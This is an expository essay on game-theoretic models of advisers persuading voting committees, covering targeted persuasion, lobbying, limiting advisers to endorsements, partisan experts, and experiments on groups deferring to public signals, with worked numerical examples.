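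In one example, a proposal gives one of three voters 1.1 and takes 1 from each of the other two. If the politician revealed the winner, the two losers would vote it down and nobody would be hurt. Instead, she names one of the losers. The other two now have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, which is worth 0.05 on average, so they vote yes. The proposal always passes, and each voter averages −0.3. In this case, the voters are worse off because she doesn't tell them which of the remaining two would win.

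In an example of their more surprising case, the proposal is good with probability 40 percent, middling with probability 40 percent and bad with probability 20 percent.

| Voter | If good | If middling | If bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| B | 6 | −4 | −5 | −0.2 |
| C | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0.4 |

All three voters want the proposal to pass if it is good and fail if it is middling or bad, and they agree that bad is worse than middling. Without advice, A and B vote no and the proposal fails.

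The politician's experiment returns "not bad" for every middling proposal and half of the good ones, and "not middling" for every bad proposal and the other half of the good ones. After "not bad", the proposal is twice as likely to be middling as good, so A expects to gain 1/3 and votes yes, as does C. After "not middling", the proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, so B expects to gain 1/2 and votes yes with C. The proposal therefore always passes, and A and B each lose 0.2 on average. The politician can win A's vote by ruling out a bad proposal and B's by ruling out a middling one, because A mainly fears a bad proposal while B dislikes a middling one almost as much as a bad one.

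Alonso and Câmara show that, in general, if a proposal needs k votes and k is less than the whole group, the politician's information makes at most k − 1 voters strictly better off. If it made k voters strictly better off, she would be telling them more than she needs to win their votes, and she could get more proposals passed by telling them less. So under simple majority rule, a majority never gains from her information and may lose.

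Under unanimity, the politician can't leave any voter worse off, because she has to convince all of them with the same information. In the example, her best option is to commit to a test that stops one bad proposal in five and passes everything else. A and B then break even and C averages 0.48, so every voter does better than under majority rule. Alonso and Câmara prove that voters who rank the states alike, and agree on what to do in each, always prefer unanimity or are indifferent. They prefer it because the politician has to give them better information.

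The test under unanimity depends on her ability to commit, just as the engineer's published test did. The reports "not bad" and "not middling" don't, because both lead to approval and she has no reason to send the wrong one. Alonso and Câmara distinguish collective persuasion, which moves beliefs in a direction that all voters regard as good news, from targeted persuasion, which then gives different coalitions different reasons to vote yes. Targeted persuasion works just as well with cheap talk, provided that every message leads to approval.

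The harm requires messages that convey more than a yes or no. When Alonso and Câmara let the politician communicate through an endorser instead of an experiment, the endorser generally has to specify which coalition should approve. Schnakenberg's *The downsides of information transmission and voting* therefore considers restricting messages to plain endorsements as one remedy.

### Lobbying one's friends

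Schnakenberg (2017), in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting*, applied the same mechanism to interest groups. A group that knows something about a bill can use different messages to win over different coalitions of legislators. If access to legislators is costly, the group prefers to inform those already sympathetic to it, who can then use the information to persuade their less sympathetic colleagues.

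The evidence suggests that lobbyists mostly talk to legislators who agree with them. This is puzzling if they influence votes by providing information, because one would then expect them to focus on undecided and hostile legislators. Schnakenberg's model fits this pattern, since a lobbyist in the model can gain from informing an ally even though the ally's own vote is safe. The model also implies that informational lobbying makes legislators worse off ex ante, so a lobbyist who talks only to allies may still change the outcome for the worse.

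### When advice helps the group

Alonso and Câmara point out that a politician with the same preferences as the voters always benefits them. An adviser with somewhat different preferences can also benefit them, so the risk of harm is not a reason for groups to refuse advice in general.

Suppose there are four equally likely states. In each of the first three, a different voter loses 4 from the proposal and the other two gain 1 each. In the fourth, all three voters gain 1. Without advice, each voter expects to lose 1/4, so the proposal fails. The adviser gets a fee if it passes, but her payoff also includes the sum of the voters' gains and losses. That sum is −2 in each of the three states where one voter loses.

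If the adviser's fee is below 2, she wants the proposal to pass only when it is good for everyone. She recommends it in that state and keeps quiet in the others, so the voters can trust her recommendation, and each averages 1/4. If her fee is above 2, she wants the proposal to pass in every state, so she would always recommend it. But she can still get it passed by announcing the state truthfully, because at least two voters gain in each state. Every voter then averages −1/4. She reveals more information under the higher fee than under the lower one, and the voters would be better off without it.

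The voters can also be safe because they are similar. If they all have the same payoffs, the majority behaves like a single person and the earlier proof applies. It is also enough that they can be ranked from easiest to hardest to persuade, with the same ranking after every message. The voter in the middle is then always on the winning side of a majority vote, so he can't lose on average. With only two states this is easy to satisfy. For instance, three council members might each gain 1 from a good solar plant and lose 2, 3 and 4 respectively from a bad one. They would need different odds before voting to build, but any report that convinces the most cautious member also convinces the other two.

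In the example with good, middling and bad proposals, A is easier to persuade than B after "not bad" but harder to persuade after "not middling". Whether credible advice can leave the voters worse off therefore depends on whether they respond to news in a similar way, and they may not do so even if they agree about what to do in each state.

### Public messages and private ones

In these examples the adviser speaks to all the voters at once. An audience can make her more believable, because a claim that pleases one listener may displease another. Habu (2023), in *Essays on Strategic Communication*, describes a politician who tells a voter that she shares the voter's interests. She could say this to anyone in private. If she says it in front of a second voter with directly opposed interests, she hurts her standing with that voter, so the first has more reason to believe her.

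If the adviser in the opening example spoke to A, B and C separately, she could tell each of them that somebody else would pay. If a third vote were of any use to her, she would say this whether or not it was true. The voters would therefore learn nothing from her assurances and would reject the proposal, leaving none of them worse off.

Du, Li and Xu (2026) prove a general version of this in *Going Public*. A chairperson runs a test, decides whether to propose a project and then talks to the members, a given number of whom must approve it. Each member has a small chance of voting at random, so every vote might matter. When she talks to members privately, she therefore always gives each one the message most likely to win him over, so he learns only that she has proposed the project. She can achieve in public any outcome that she can achieve in private.

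When payoffs are linear in the state, speaking publicly can be strictly better for the chairperson only if two members are what Du and colleagues call conflicting allies, who each share some interests with her but disagree with each other. For example, suppose the state is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, the project needs only one approval, and the chairperson wants it in both cases. One member gets 0.3 minus the state from the project and the other gets the state minus 0.7. At the average state of 0.5, both would refuse. If she announces the state publicly, one member gains 0.1 and approves, while the other loses 0.5. Either announcement wins her the one approval she needs, so the project always goes ahead and each member loses 0.2 on average.

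Private messages can do harm, though. In *Persuading part of an audience*, Salcedo (2019) considers a politician who needs just over half the votes and can send each voter a targeted advertisement. The voters have identical preferences and want to elect her only if she is more likely to be good than bad. If she is good, she tells all of them so. If she is bad, she picks a bare majority at random and tells those voters that she is good. A voter who receives this message knows it may be a lie, but also that he was more likely to receive it if it were true.

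If the voters start out 40 percent sure that she is good, the message raises this to about 57 percent in a large electorate, and she wins whether she is good or bad. Suppose a good politician is worth 1 to each voter and a bad one −1. Each voter's average payoff is then −0.2, even though there was no disagreement among the voters to exploit.

This depends on the politician being content with a bare majority. If she thought some of her supporters might stay at home, she would want to tell everybody that she was good, and the message would lose its credibility. This seems to be the main reason Salcedo reaches such different conclusions about private talk from Du and colleagues.

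The harm also depends on how people vote. Salcedo's voters each want to cast the right vote given what they believe. A voter who cared about the result would instead consider only the cases where his vote could change it. If the politician is good, everyone supports her and no single vote matters, but if she is bad, she has a bare majority and every vote for her is decisive. He should therefore vote against her, even though he thinks she is probably good.

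This kind of reasoning makes no difference in the public examples, because all voters have the same information and a voter learns nothing about the state from being decisive. Alonso and Câmara therefore assume that voters support whichever option looks better given their current beliefs.

A public adviser can also do harm when voters have information of their own. Suppose three voters each have a private hunch about which of two options is right, and each hunch has a 70 percent chance of being correct, independently of the others. If they all vote on their hunches, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. Now suppose an adviser who is right 75 percent of the time announces her opinion. She is more reliable than any one voter, so each may be inclined to follow her, but if all of them do, the group is right only 75 percent of the time.

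Jeong (2018), in *Using Cheap Talk to Polarize or Unify a Group of Decision Makers*, shows that voters may ignore their private information and vote as an expert wishes even when they know she is biased. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, also found cause for concern in a laboratory experiment on majority voting, and concluded that hearing expert opinions can help or harm collective decisions.

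## What does limiting an adviser to endorsements preserve, and what does it remove?

The adviser who got A, B and C to pass a proposal that left each of them worse off by 1/3 on average needed three messages, one for each pair of voters she might have to win over. If she could have said only "approve" or "reject", she would have had two messages, too few for this strategy.

In *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, Schnakenberg asks how the designer of an institution could prevent an expert from talking voters into decisions that leave all or most of them worse off, without losing the advice that helps them. He considers limiting the expert to endorsements, encouraging competition between experts, and having voters decide one dimension of a policy at a time. None of these removes the problem completely, but he finds that endorsements avoid the worst manipulation and preserve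 beneficial information.

The examples and proofs below are reconstructions, not Schnakenberg's own. They suggest that manipulation is worst when it harms every voter, and that an adviser limited to endorsements can still harm most voters.

### One listener and a yes-or-no decision

A lone decision-maker with a yes-or-no choice may lose nothing when the adviser is limited to endorsements. Suppose the manager must accept or reject a project whose value to him, v, is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and only the engineer knows v. Rejection is worth 0 to both, and acceptance is worth v + b to her, where b is between 0 and 1. She therefore wants him to accept whenever v is above −b.

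If she can only say "approve" or "reject", she approves when v is above −b. The average value of the projects she approves is (1 − b)/2, which is positive, so he accepts them. The average value of the ones she rejects is −(1 + b)/2, so he turns them down. His expected payoff is

½ ∫ v dv, taken from −b to 1, which equals (1 − b²)/4.

Without advice the decision-maker gets 0, and if he knew v himself he would get 1/4. With b = 0.2, the adviser's recommendation is worth 0.24 to him, or 96 percent of the value of full information. With b = 0.5, it is worth 0.1875, or 75 percent. The advice becomes worthless only when b reaches 1 and she approves everything.

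A full report would not help him. Each message the engineer could send leads him to accept with some probability. She chooses a message with the highest probability of acceptance when v is above −b, and one with the lowest when v is below −b. Her messages therefore fall into two groups, and he could treat all the messages in a group as the same message without changing what he does. He would like to know whether an approved project is worth 0.6 or −0.1, but if he acted on her answer, she would always say 0.6.

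In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) prove the same result for an adviser with imperfect evidence about whether a project is good or bad. Any informative equilibrium with more than two messages has a counterpart with two messages that gives both sides the same payoffs. Their examples include a loan officer who earns a reward for each completed loan and a bank that makes the final decision.

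They also show that the outcome is the same as if the decision-maker had let the adviser decide. In the example above, the manager accepts every project the engineer wants, including those with v between −b and 0, which he would have rejected if he had known v. With b = 0.5, those make up one project in four. So limiting an adviser to endorsements doesn't reduce her influence over a single listener who follows them.

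In the model of Garfagnini and colleagues, a decision-maker who starts out inclined to reject should ignore an adviser whose bias toward acceptance is above a certain limit. Such an adviser would gain if she could commit to acting as though her bias were exactly at the limit, because he would then give weight to her approval. If he starts out inclined to accept, her advice is useful whatever her bias, because she says "reject" only about projects that look bad even to her, so he has no reason to doubt her rejections.

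### When it matters how sure the adviser is

This changes if the decision-maker has evidence of his own. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and accepting it gives the manager 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The manager and the engineer have studied it separately, and each has a private estimate of the chance that it is good. Each estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. The engineer gets the same payoffs as the manager, plus an extra 0.25 when he accepts a good project.

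This is a case of the model that Garfagnini and colleagues analyse. In the equilibrium their equations give, the engineer says "approve" if she thinks the chance is at least 39 percent. The manager follows her advice if his own estimate is between 30 and 80 percent. Whatever she says, he rejects the project if his estimate is below 30 percent and accepts it if his estimate is above 80 percent.

The manager would now benefit from knowing how confident the adviser is. If his own estimate is 20 percent and hers is 95, the two together favour acceptance, but if hers is 45 they don't. If she says only "approve", he can't tell which estimate she holds. She has some reason to tell him, since she too loses if he accepts a bad project. Garfagnini and colleagues show that an equilibrium with three messages exists in this case, and that the manager does better in it than with two messages.

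| What the manager has to go on | His expected payoff |
|---|---|
| His own estimate only | 0.250 |
| His estimate and a yes or no | 0.310 |
| His estimate and one of three messages | 0.318 |
| Both estimates in full | 0.333 |

The third message helps, but much less than the first two. Most of what the engineer can usefully convey is whether she is for or against.

The same issue arises when a decision is a matter of degree. The manager choosing the size of a plant wants to know how large it should be, not just whether it should be large. If the engineer has only two messages, she says "small" when the best size is below 1/2 − 2b and "large" when it is above. By the loss formula for Crawford and Sobel's model, the manager's gain over having no advice is 1/16 − b². The table compares this gain with the gain in the equilibrium that has the most intervals.

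| Bias b | Messages in the best equilibrium | Loss in the best equilibrium | Loss with two messages | Share of the gain that two messages keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0209 | 78% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0224 | 87% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0272 | 98% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 | 100% |

The share approaches 75 percent as the bias shrinks to zero, and it never falls below that. A heavily biased engineer could not credibly say much more than "small" or "large", so limiting her to those words removes little or nothing.

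Limiting a nearly honest engineer (b = 0.01) to two messages keeps 78 percent of the gain, but it makes the manager's remaining loss more than six times as large. His typical error rises from about 0.06 to about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the best size is 0.02, he builds 0.24, because he has heard only "small". The restriction therefore does the most damage when the adviser is nearly honest, which is also when it is least needed. This is a problem for a designer who must set the rule before knowing who the adviser will be.

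The number of options also matters. The salesperson with two products needed only two messages to say credibly which was better, but she would need ten to name the best of ten products.

### Advisers who may be partisans

So far the manager has known the engineer's bias. In *Fake Experts* (Lahr and Winkelmann, 2019), a decision-maker consults many advisers without knowing which to trust. Some share her interests, while others are partisans who want a particular answer whatever the facts. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator asks a panel of scientists whether to approve a drug, and some of them may have financial ties to the manufacturer. Should she give more weight to the scientists who say they are certain?

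If a decision-maker gives more weight to advisers who say they are surer, the partisans will all say they are certain. Suppose that half of the honest advisers have strong evidence, which makes them 90 percent sure of their answer, and the other half have weak evidence, which makes them 60 percent sure. Without partisans, one strong opinion should count as much as about five weak ones. If one adviser in ten is a partisan, with equal numbers on each side, and all the partisans claim to have strong evidence, strong opinions are right only about 83 percent of the time. Each should then count as much as about four weak ones.

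If six advisers in ten are partisans, strong opinions are right only 60 percent of the time, the same as weak ones. The decision-maker then does best to count the advisers on each side and ignore how sure they say they are. Lahr and Winkelmann prove that this happens whenever there are enough partisans on both sides and every honest adviser has at least some evidence one way or the other. The most informative equilibrium then has only two messages and works like a vote, though the decision-maker may require more than a simple majority to act.

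Nobody has to impose the restriction here, and imposing it would remove no useful information. With fewer partisans, it would still remove some, because the partisans imitate only the most confident honest advisers. The decision-maker therefore limits how much weight any one opinion can carry, but she can still believe fine distinctions among the more moderate opinions. In the plant-size example, by contrast, a known bias made everything the engineer said less precise.

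The decision-maker is worse off when she doesn't know which advisers are partisan than when she faces the same number of known partisans. She can ignore an adviser she knows to be partisan, though she loses whatever that adviser knew. If she can't identify the partisans, she also has to discount the honest advisers who have the best evidence.

For the same reason, the best panel depends on how many partisans there are. Lahr and Winkelmann compare a generalist, who is right 60 percent of the time on every question, with a specialist, who knows the answer for certain one time in five and otherwise has no idea. When everyone is honest, the specialist is more useful because he can say when he is certain. When there are many partisans, a claim to be certain is weak evidence, and a panel whose members vary more in how much they know can do worse than a panel of generalists.

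### Why two messages can't harm every voter

Voters can gain more from the restriction than a single listener can, as in the example of A, B and C, where one voter loses 3 and the other two gain 1 each.

Suppose the adviser uses only two messages, saying "approve" if A will lose and "reject" if B or C will. After "approve", B and C know that they will gain, so they pass the proposal. After "reject", A knows that he will gain, but B and C each face an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 3, so they vote no and the proposal fails. The adviser would therefore say "approve" in every state, and the voters would learn nothing from it.

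The proposal also fails under every other way of using two messages. Suppose it had some chance of passing. Since the adviser always wants it to pass, she uses only messages that give it the best possible chance, so at least two voters are willing to vote yes after each message. With only three voters, at least one of them must be willing to vote yes after both messages. That voter expects to get at least 0 from the proposal after either message, so he must expect at least 0 on average. But every voter's average is −1/3, so the proposal can't pass, and each voter gets 0, as he would without advice.

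The restriction also preserves helpful advice. In the example with a fourth state, in which the proposal was good for everyone, the adviser with the low fee needs just two messages to recommend it only in that state, so the voters keep the whole benefit. The adviser with the high fee can't get the proposal passed with two messages, so each voter gets 0 instead of losing 1/4. The rule helps voters even if they don't know how large the adviser's fee is. This matches Schnakenberg's finding.

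The argument extends to any committee with an odd number of members that decides by simple majority. Suppose the committee would reject a proposal without advice. If only one of the two messages leads it to pass the proposal, the majority who vote yes don't expect to lose by doing so, and after the other message they get the same outcome as without advice. If both messages lead it to pass the proposal, the two majorities share at least one member, and that member doesn't expect to lose after either message. So at least one member always expects to be no worse off with the advice than without it. The same reasoning works in reverse if the committee would have passed the proposal without advice, because blocking a proposal in an odd-numbered committee also takes a majority.

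To harm everyone, an adviser who wants a proposal to pass needs at least as many messages as the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member who belongs to all of them. For an adviser who wants it to fail, the same rule applies to blocking coalitions. The minimum numbers of messages for a committee of nine are as follows.

| Votes needed to pass | Fewest messages with which an adviser in favour can harm everyone | Fewest messages with which an adviser against can harm everyone |
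|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 2 |
| 9 | She can't | 2 |

Requiring more votes makes it harder for an adviser to push a bad proposal through, but easier for her to stop a good one. In a committee of nine that needs six votes, any four members can block a proposal, and the committee contains two separate groups of four. So endorsements give protection in both directions only under simple majority with an odd number of members. In a committee of four that needs three votes, any two members can block a proposal, and so can the other two.

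### The harm that two messages can still do

A guarantee that at least one voter doesn't lose is fairly weak. Suppose everybody already knows that A won't lose. Either B or C will lose 3, with equal probability, and the other two voters will gain 1 each.

| State | A gets | B gets | C gets | Who votes yes if they know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B pays | 1 | −3 | 1 | A and C |
| C pays | 1 | 1 | −3 | A and B |
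| Average | 1 | −1 | −1 | |

Without advice, B and C vote the proposal down. An adviser who wants it to pass now needs only two messages, because she has only two different pairs of voters to win over. If she says "approve" when C would lose from the proposal and "reject" when B would, A and one other voter pass it every time. B and C each lose 1 on average. Together, the three voters lose 1 every time the proposal passes, as in the original example, but here A gains.

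In a larger committee, the minority who benefit can be very small. Suppose a committee of nine has one member who always gains 1, four who gain 1 in the first of two equally likely states and lose 3 in the second, and four who lose 3 in the first and gain 1 in the second. With two messages, the adviser can get the proposal passed with five votes in either state. Eight of the nine members then lose 1 on average, and only the member who always gains is better off.

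Limiting the politician to two messages also doesn't protect voters who would agree if they knew the facts. She used only two messages when she won A's vote with "not bad" and B's with "not middling", so A and B would still lose 0.2 each. But her scheme for the proposal that gave one voter 1.1 and took 1 from each of the others needed three messages, one for each voter she might name as a loser. With only two, the scheme would fail, and each voter would get 0 instead of losing 0.3.

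The harm in the first of these examples depends on a majority voting yes when the adviser says "reject", which seems an odd way to use the word. If the voters took "reject" as a reason to vote no, the adviser would never say it, so "approve" would carry no information, and B and C would vote the proposal down.

Under simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, an adviser limited to two messages can't leave a majority worse off if "approve" always leads to a proposal passing and "reject" always leads to its failing. Suppose the group would have rejected the proposal without advice. The majority who vote yes after "approve" don't expect to lose by it, and after "reject" they get the same outcome as without advice. If the group would have passed the proposal without advice, the same reasoning applies to the majority who vote no after "reject". A minority can still lose, as it can under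 majority rule without an adviser.

Much of the protection depends on voters taking the adviser's words at face value, which a designer can't ensure by limiting her to two words. Voters' reactions are likely to differ most when they disagree about the adviser herself. If a landlords' association says "reject", tenants may take this as a good reason to vote yes, and the association may know it. It would also be a mistake to let the adviser choose between "approve because it saves money" and "approve because it reduces pollution", since those two messages might be all she needs to win over different majorities.

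Under a unanimity rule, an adviser limited to two messages can harm every voter, because each voter can block a proposal alone. Suppose A and B must both agree to a proposal. In one of two equally likely states, A loses 1 and B gains 3. In the other, B loses 1 and A gains 3. Each expects to gain 1 on average, so without advice the proposal passes. An adviser who wants it to fail says "approve" if A would lose and "reject" if B would lose. The voters can then infer who would lose, and that voter vetoes the proposal. It fails in both states, so both voters get 0 instead of an average of 1.

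### How a third message gets in

Under simple majority, the restriction protects A, B and C in the original example because the adviser needs three messages to harm them and has only two. Anything that gives her a third message can bring the harm back.

Silence is the most obvious third message. An adviser who may stay silent can say "approve" when A would lose, "reject" when B would lose and nothing when C would lose. The proposal then passes every time, and each voter loses 1/3 on average. A rule that limits her to two messages must therefore either require her to answer or count silence as one of the two answers.

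Strength of wording works the same way. "Approve" and "strongly approve" are different messages if voters react to them differently, and so are endorsements in the first and last weeks of a campaign. Fixing the wording and the date would stop advisers from sending these extra messages, but it would also stop them from expressing honest differences in confidence, which were useful to the manager with his own estimate.

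An adviser who speaks on several proposals is harder to limit. Suppose the voters are also choosing a name for the town's new car park, and her opinion won't affect their choice of name. She can then use her verdict on the name to help tell them who would pay for the main proposal. Two yes-or-no verdicts give her four possible combinations, and ten give her 1,024. Two allied advisers who both know the state also have four combinations between them, even if each speaks on only one proposal.

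The voters would need to understand the code, which seems unlikely if she had never advised them before, and explaining it to them would break the rule. But a lobbyist who has dealt with the same committee for years might not have to explain it. She may also work through an allied legislator, as in Schnakenberg's model of lobbying. If the rule covers only what the lobbyist herself says in public, her ally can still tell each legislator whatever is most likely to win his vote.

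*Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) gives another reason to limit what an adviser can say over time. In its model, listeners don't know whether the adviser wants them to take the right action or the wrong one. A bad adviser sends messages that a good one might plausibly have sent in a different state, and listeners can still disagree about the state after infinitely many messages. A policymaker who expects this to mislead people may therefore limit the adviser to a finite number of messages.

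Endorsements also have to be public to protect voters. Each voter in Salcedo's example either received the politician's advertisement or didn't, yet each lost 0.2 on average. An adviser who can choose each voter's message separately can distribute two messages among n voters in 2ⁿ ways.

Finally, the third message can come from someone unconnected to the adviser. Suppose a newspaper finds out whether A would lose from the proposal and reports it accurately before the vote. If A would lose, B and C know that they will gain, and they pass it. If A would gain, A votes for it, and the adviser needs only one more vote. The adviser can win that vote by using "approve" and "reject", which the rule allows, to signal whether B or C would lose. The proposal therefore always passes, and each voter again loses 1/3 on average.

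## When do endorsements make decisions worse?

So far we have assumed that the proposal is already written, that voters know nothing about the state themselves, and that the adviser knows it for certain. Endorsements can make decisions worse when any of these assumptions fails.

### When politicians court the endorser

Chakraborty, Ghosh and Roy (2020), in *Expert Captured Democracies*, model an election with a biased adviser. Two parties that care only about winning each commit to a policy. The adviser, who alone knows the state of the world, then publicly endorses one party. After the vote, the winner carries out its policy.

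Suppose the election is about the size of the plant. As before, the best size s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the engineer wants s + 0.08. Voters may want different sizes, but the median voter, who has as many voters on one side of him as on the other, wants exactly s. The figures that follow come from applying the formulas of Chakraborty and colleagues to this case. Without the engineer, both parties promise 0.5, and the median voter's expected loss is 0.0833.

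Now suppose one party promises 0.54 while the other stays at 0.5. The engineer prefers the larger plant if the size she wants is above 0.52, the halfway point, which happens when s is above 0.44. The voters know this and are still better off following her, because the best size averages 0.72 when she endorses the larger plant and 0.22 when she endorses the smaller one. The party that promised 0.54 therefore wins 56 percent of the time.

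Its rival has to respond, and the only stable outcome is for both to promise 0.58, the average of the sizes the engineer wants. A party that then went up to 0.60 or down to 0.56 would get her endorsement only 49 percent of the time. But because both parties promise the same size, her endorsement gives voters no useful information. The median voter's loss rises to 0.0833 + 0.08², or 0.0897, because he chooses without that information and gets a plant that is on average 0.08 too big for him.

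The harm grows with the engineer's bias until b = 1/4, where the loss is 0.1458, and then shrinks. If she wants a much larger plant than the voters do, they stop believing her when she endorses the larger of two plants, so the parties have less reason to please her. At b = 1/2 she has no influence.

Schnakenberg's finding that endorsements avoid the worst manipulation concerns a proposal whose content doesn't depend on the adviser. The adviser's endorsement would help here too if the parties couldn't change their platforms. At fixed platforms of 0.4 and 0.6, the median voter would lose 0.093 without the endorsement and 0.045 with it. The endorsement does harm because the parties choose their platforms with it in mind.

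Endorsements can also make every voter worse off. If the proposal is fixed and an odd-numbered committee decides by simple majority, two messages always leave at least one voter no worse off. But a voter whose bias is below 0.04 prefers 0.5 to 0.58 on average, so if every voter's bias is below 0.04, they all lose from the engineer's endorsements.

### Advice before the platforms are written

The engineer is much more useful if she speaks before the parties choose their platforms and says nothing afterwards. Both parties then promise whatever is best for the median voter given what she has said. The outcome is the same as if she had advised him directly, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, and his loss is 0.0263.

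His loss falls to 0.0124 if she can also endorse a party later, even though endorsements on their own hurt him. In the most informative equilibrium, she first tells the parties which of four intervals s is in.

| Best size lies between | Both parties promise | Average size the median voter wants | Average size she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.08 and 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
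| 0.36 and 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.68 and 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

When she advised the manager directly, each interval had to be 0.32 longer than the one below it. Here the top two intervals have the same length. The messages for those two intervals leave enough uncertainty for her later endorsement to sway the voters, so the parties promise what she wants on average, and she has less to gain from exaggerating. The message "between 0 and 0.08" leaves too little uncertainty for her endorsement to sway them, so the parties promise what the median voter wants.

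Chakraborty and colleagues compare this to delegation, in which a decision-maker accepts somewhat biased decisions because they are better informed. Accepting the bias is worthwhile only if it is moderate, and the limit in their model is 5/18, or about 0.28.

| When the engineer speaks | Median voter's loss if b = 0.08 | Median voter's loss if b = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Only after the platforms are out | 0.0897 | 0.1233 |
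| Only before | 0.0263 | 0.0833 |
| Before and after | 0.0124 | 0.0937 |

A rule that allowed only endorsements of parties would therefore be a serious mistake in this setting. Once the parties have announced their platforms, the engineer can't credibly say more than which one she prefers, so the rule would remove only the helpful advice she gives before then.

But when she speaks matters much more than how many words she can use. If she could say only "small" or "large" before the parties chose, and nothing afterwards, the median voter would lose 0.0272, almost the same as with her best advice at that stage.

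In the model, the parties court the endorser in this way because they care only about winning and can commit to exact policies. Parties that cared only about the public interest would promise what is best for the median voter. If parties could commit only to a candidate with known views, both would choose one who agreed with the median voter, and endorsements would no longer distort anything. The result also depends on voters following an endorsement whenever it is credible, because parties have little to gain from courting an adviser whom voters ignore.

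### When voters stop using what they know

An adviser can harm a group even if she has no bias and nobody courts her. Kawamura and Vlaseros tested this in a laboratory in Edinburgh, where committees of seven or fifteen people guessed whether a prize was in a blue or a yellow box. Each member saw a private signal that was right 65 percent of the time. In some committees, everybody also saw a public signal that was right 70 percent of the time. The members voted without talking, and all earned more if the majority was right. Each committee played sixty rounds and saw the correct answer and the vote count after each one.

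The public signal amounts to an honest adviser's endorsement of blue or yellow. A person deciding alone should follow it, because it is right 70 percent of the time and the person's own signal is right only 65 percent of the time. But a group does better if all its members vote on their own signals, as with the three voters and their hunches. A committee of seven that votes this way is right 80.0 percent of the time, and a committee of fifteen 88.7 percent.

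In theory, the adviser can add slightly to this. In the best equilibrium that Kawamura and Vlaseros consider for fifteen members, a member whose signal disagrees with the public one sticks with his own 97.5 percent of the time, and the committee is right 88.8 percent of the time. But in another equilibrium, everyone follows the adviser, and the committee is right only 70 percent of the time. Nobody gains by voting differently, because no single vote can change the result.

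The actual committees behaved much more like the second. When the two signals disagreed, members followed their own only 35 percent of the time in committees of seven and 31 percent in committees of fifteen. The majority agreed with the adviser in 97.8 percent of the smaller committees' decisions and in all of the larger committees' decisions. This barely changed over the sixty rounds.

| Committee | Right without the adviser | Right with the adviser |
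|---|---|---|
| Seven members | 70.0% | 73.9% |
| Fifteen members | 82.8% | 70.0% |

The difference is statistically significant only for the larger committees. The smaller ones did worse without the adviser than theory predicts, largely because members sometimes voted against their own signals. The experiment therefore shows a large loss from advice when many people each know a little, but it doesn't show that advice harms small groups.

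The instructions never used the word "expert", so the members weren't deferring to a title. When the public signal was right only 60 percent of the time, members mostly kept to their own signals, so they seem to have followed the 70 percent signal because it was more accurate. Kawamura and Vlaseros also asked some members whether they would rather have a computer cast all fifteen votes according to the public signal or the private ones. Only 40 percent of those who had seen the 70 percent signal correctly chose the private signals. Many people apparently don't realise how much accuracy a group gains from pooling weak information.

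The members in this experiment received their private signals for free, but voters who have to pay for information may not collect it. Malenko and Malenko (2019), in *Proxy Advisory Firms*, study firms that sell shareholders recommendations on how to vote at company meetings. They find that shareholders rely too much on an adviser with poor information and do too little research of their own. The adviser makes voting more informative only if its information is precise enough. In a 2016 draft, they stress that the adviser can make decisions worse even if it knows more than the shareholders and nobody has a conflict of interest.

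### Does a second adviser help?

A second, independent adviser may lead voters to use their own information again. Suppose two honest advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. All the voters follow the advisers when they agree, but when they disagree, their endorsements cancel out and the voters rely on their own signals.

Both advisers are right 49 percent of the time, and they disagree 42 percent of the time. A committee of fifteen is therefore right with probability 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.887, or about 86 percent. This is much better than the 70 percent it gets by following one adviser, but slightly worse than having no advisers. A committee of seven would be right about 83 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent alone.

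The second adviser also gives voters a reason to do research. A shareholder who expects everyone to follow a single recommendation has no reason to pay for research, because his vote won't matter. If two recommendations conflict, his vote might matter, though he may still leave his share of the research to others.

The benefit depends on the second adviser being independent. If she copies the first adviser half the time and the voters can't tell, the committee of fifteen is right only 78 percent of the time.

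Competition between proxy advisers can hurt as well as help. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Proxy Adviser Competition Affects the Quality of Advice* (2024), it lowers prices and would drive out poor advisers if investors cared only about quality. But it also leads advisers to slant their advice in different directions, away from the centre.

*Anonymous Accountability* (2026) describes a 2011 model by Bourjade and Jullien in which biased experts care about their reputations. Adding a second expert has opposite effects on truth-telling depending on whether the public can identify each expert's contribution or only their joint one, so hiring another adviser is not a remedy by itself.

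### What "approve" leaves out

An endorsement doesn't show how sure the adviser is or what her advice depends on. The manager with his own estimate of a project lost a little for this reason when the engineer told him only yes or no. The loss can be larger when the adviser worries about her reputation.

In *Why do experts give simple advice?*, Davies (2022) considers an adviser who wants the client to make the right decision but also wants to look competent. Suppose a doctor can tell a patient either "have the treatment" or "have the treatment only if you develop this symptom". The treatment is equally likely to be good or bad for him. If the doctor is competent, the conditional advice is right 90 percent of the time. If she isn't, the symptom is irrelevant and the advice is right half the time. Only one doctor in four is competent, and neither the doctor nor the patient knows whether she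 is.

The simple advice is right half the time whoever gives it, while the conditional advice is right 60 percent of the time on average. The patient would prefer the conditional advice, but he also judges the doctor by whether it turns out to be right. He raises his estimate that she is competent from 25 to 37.5 percent if it is right and lowers it to about 6 percent if it is wrong. After the simple advice, his estimate stays at 25 percent whatever happens, because he doesn't know which symptoms she should have mentioned.

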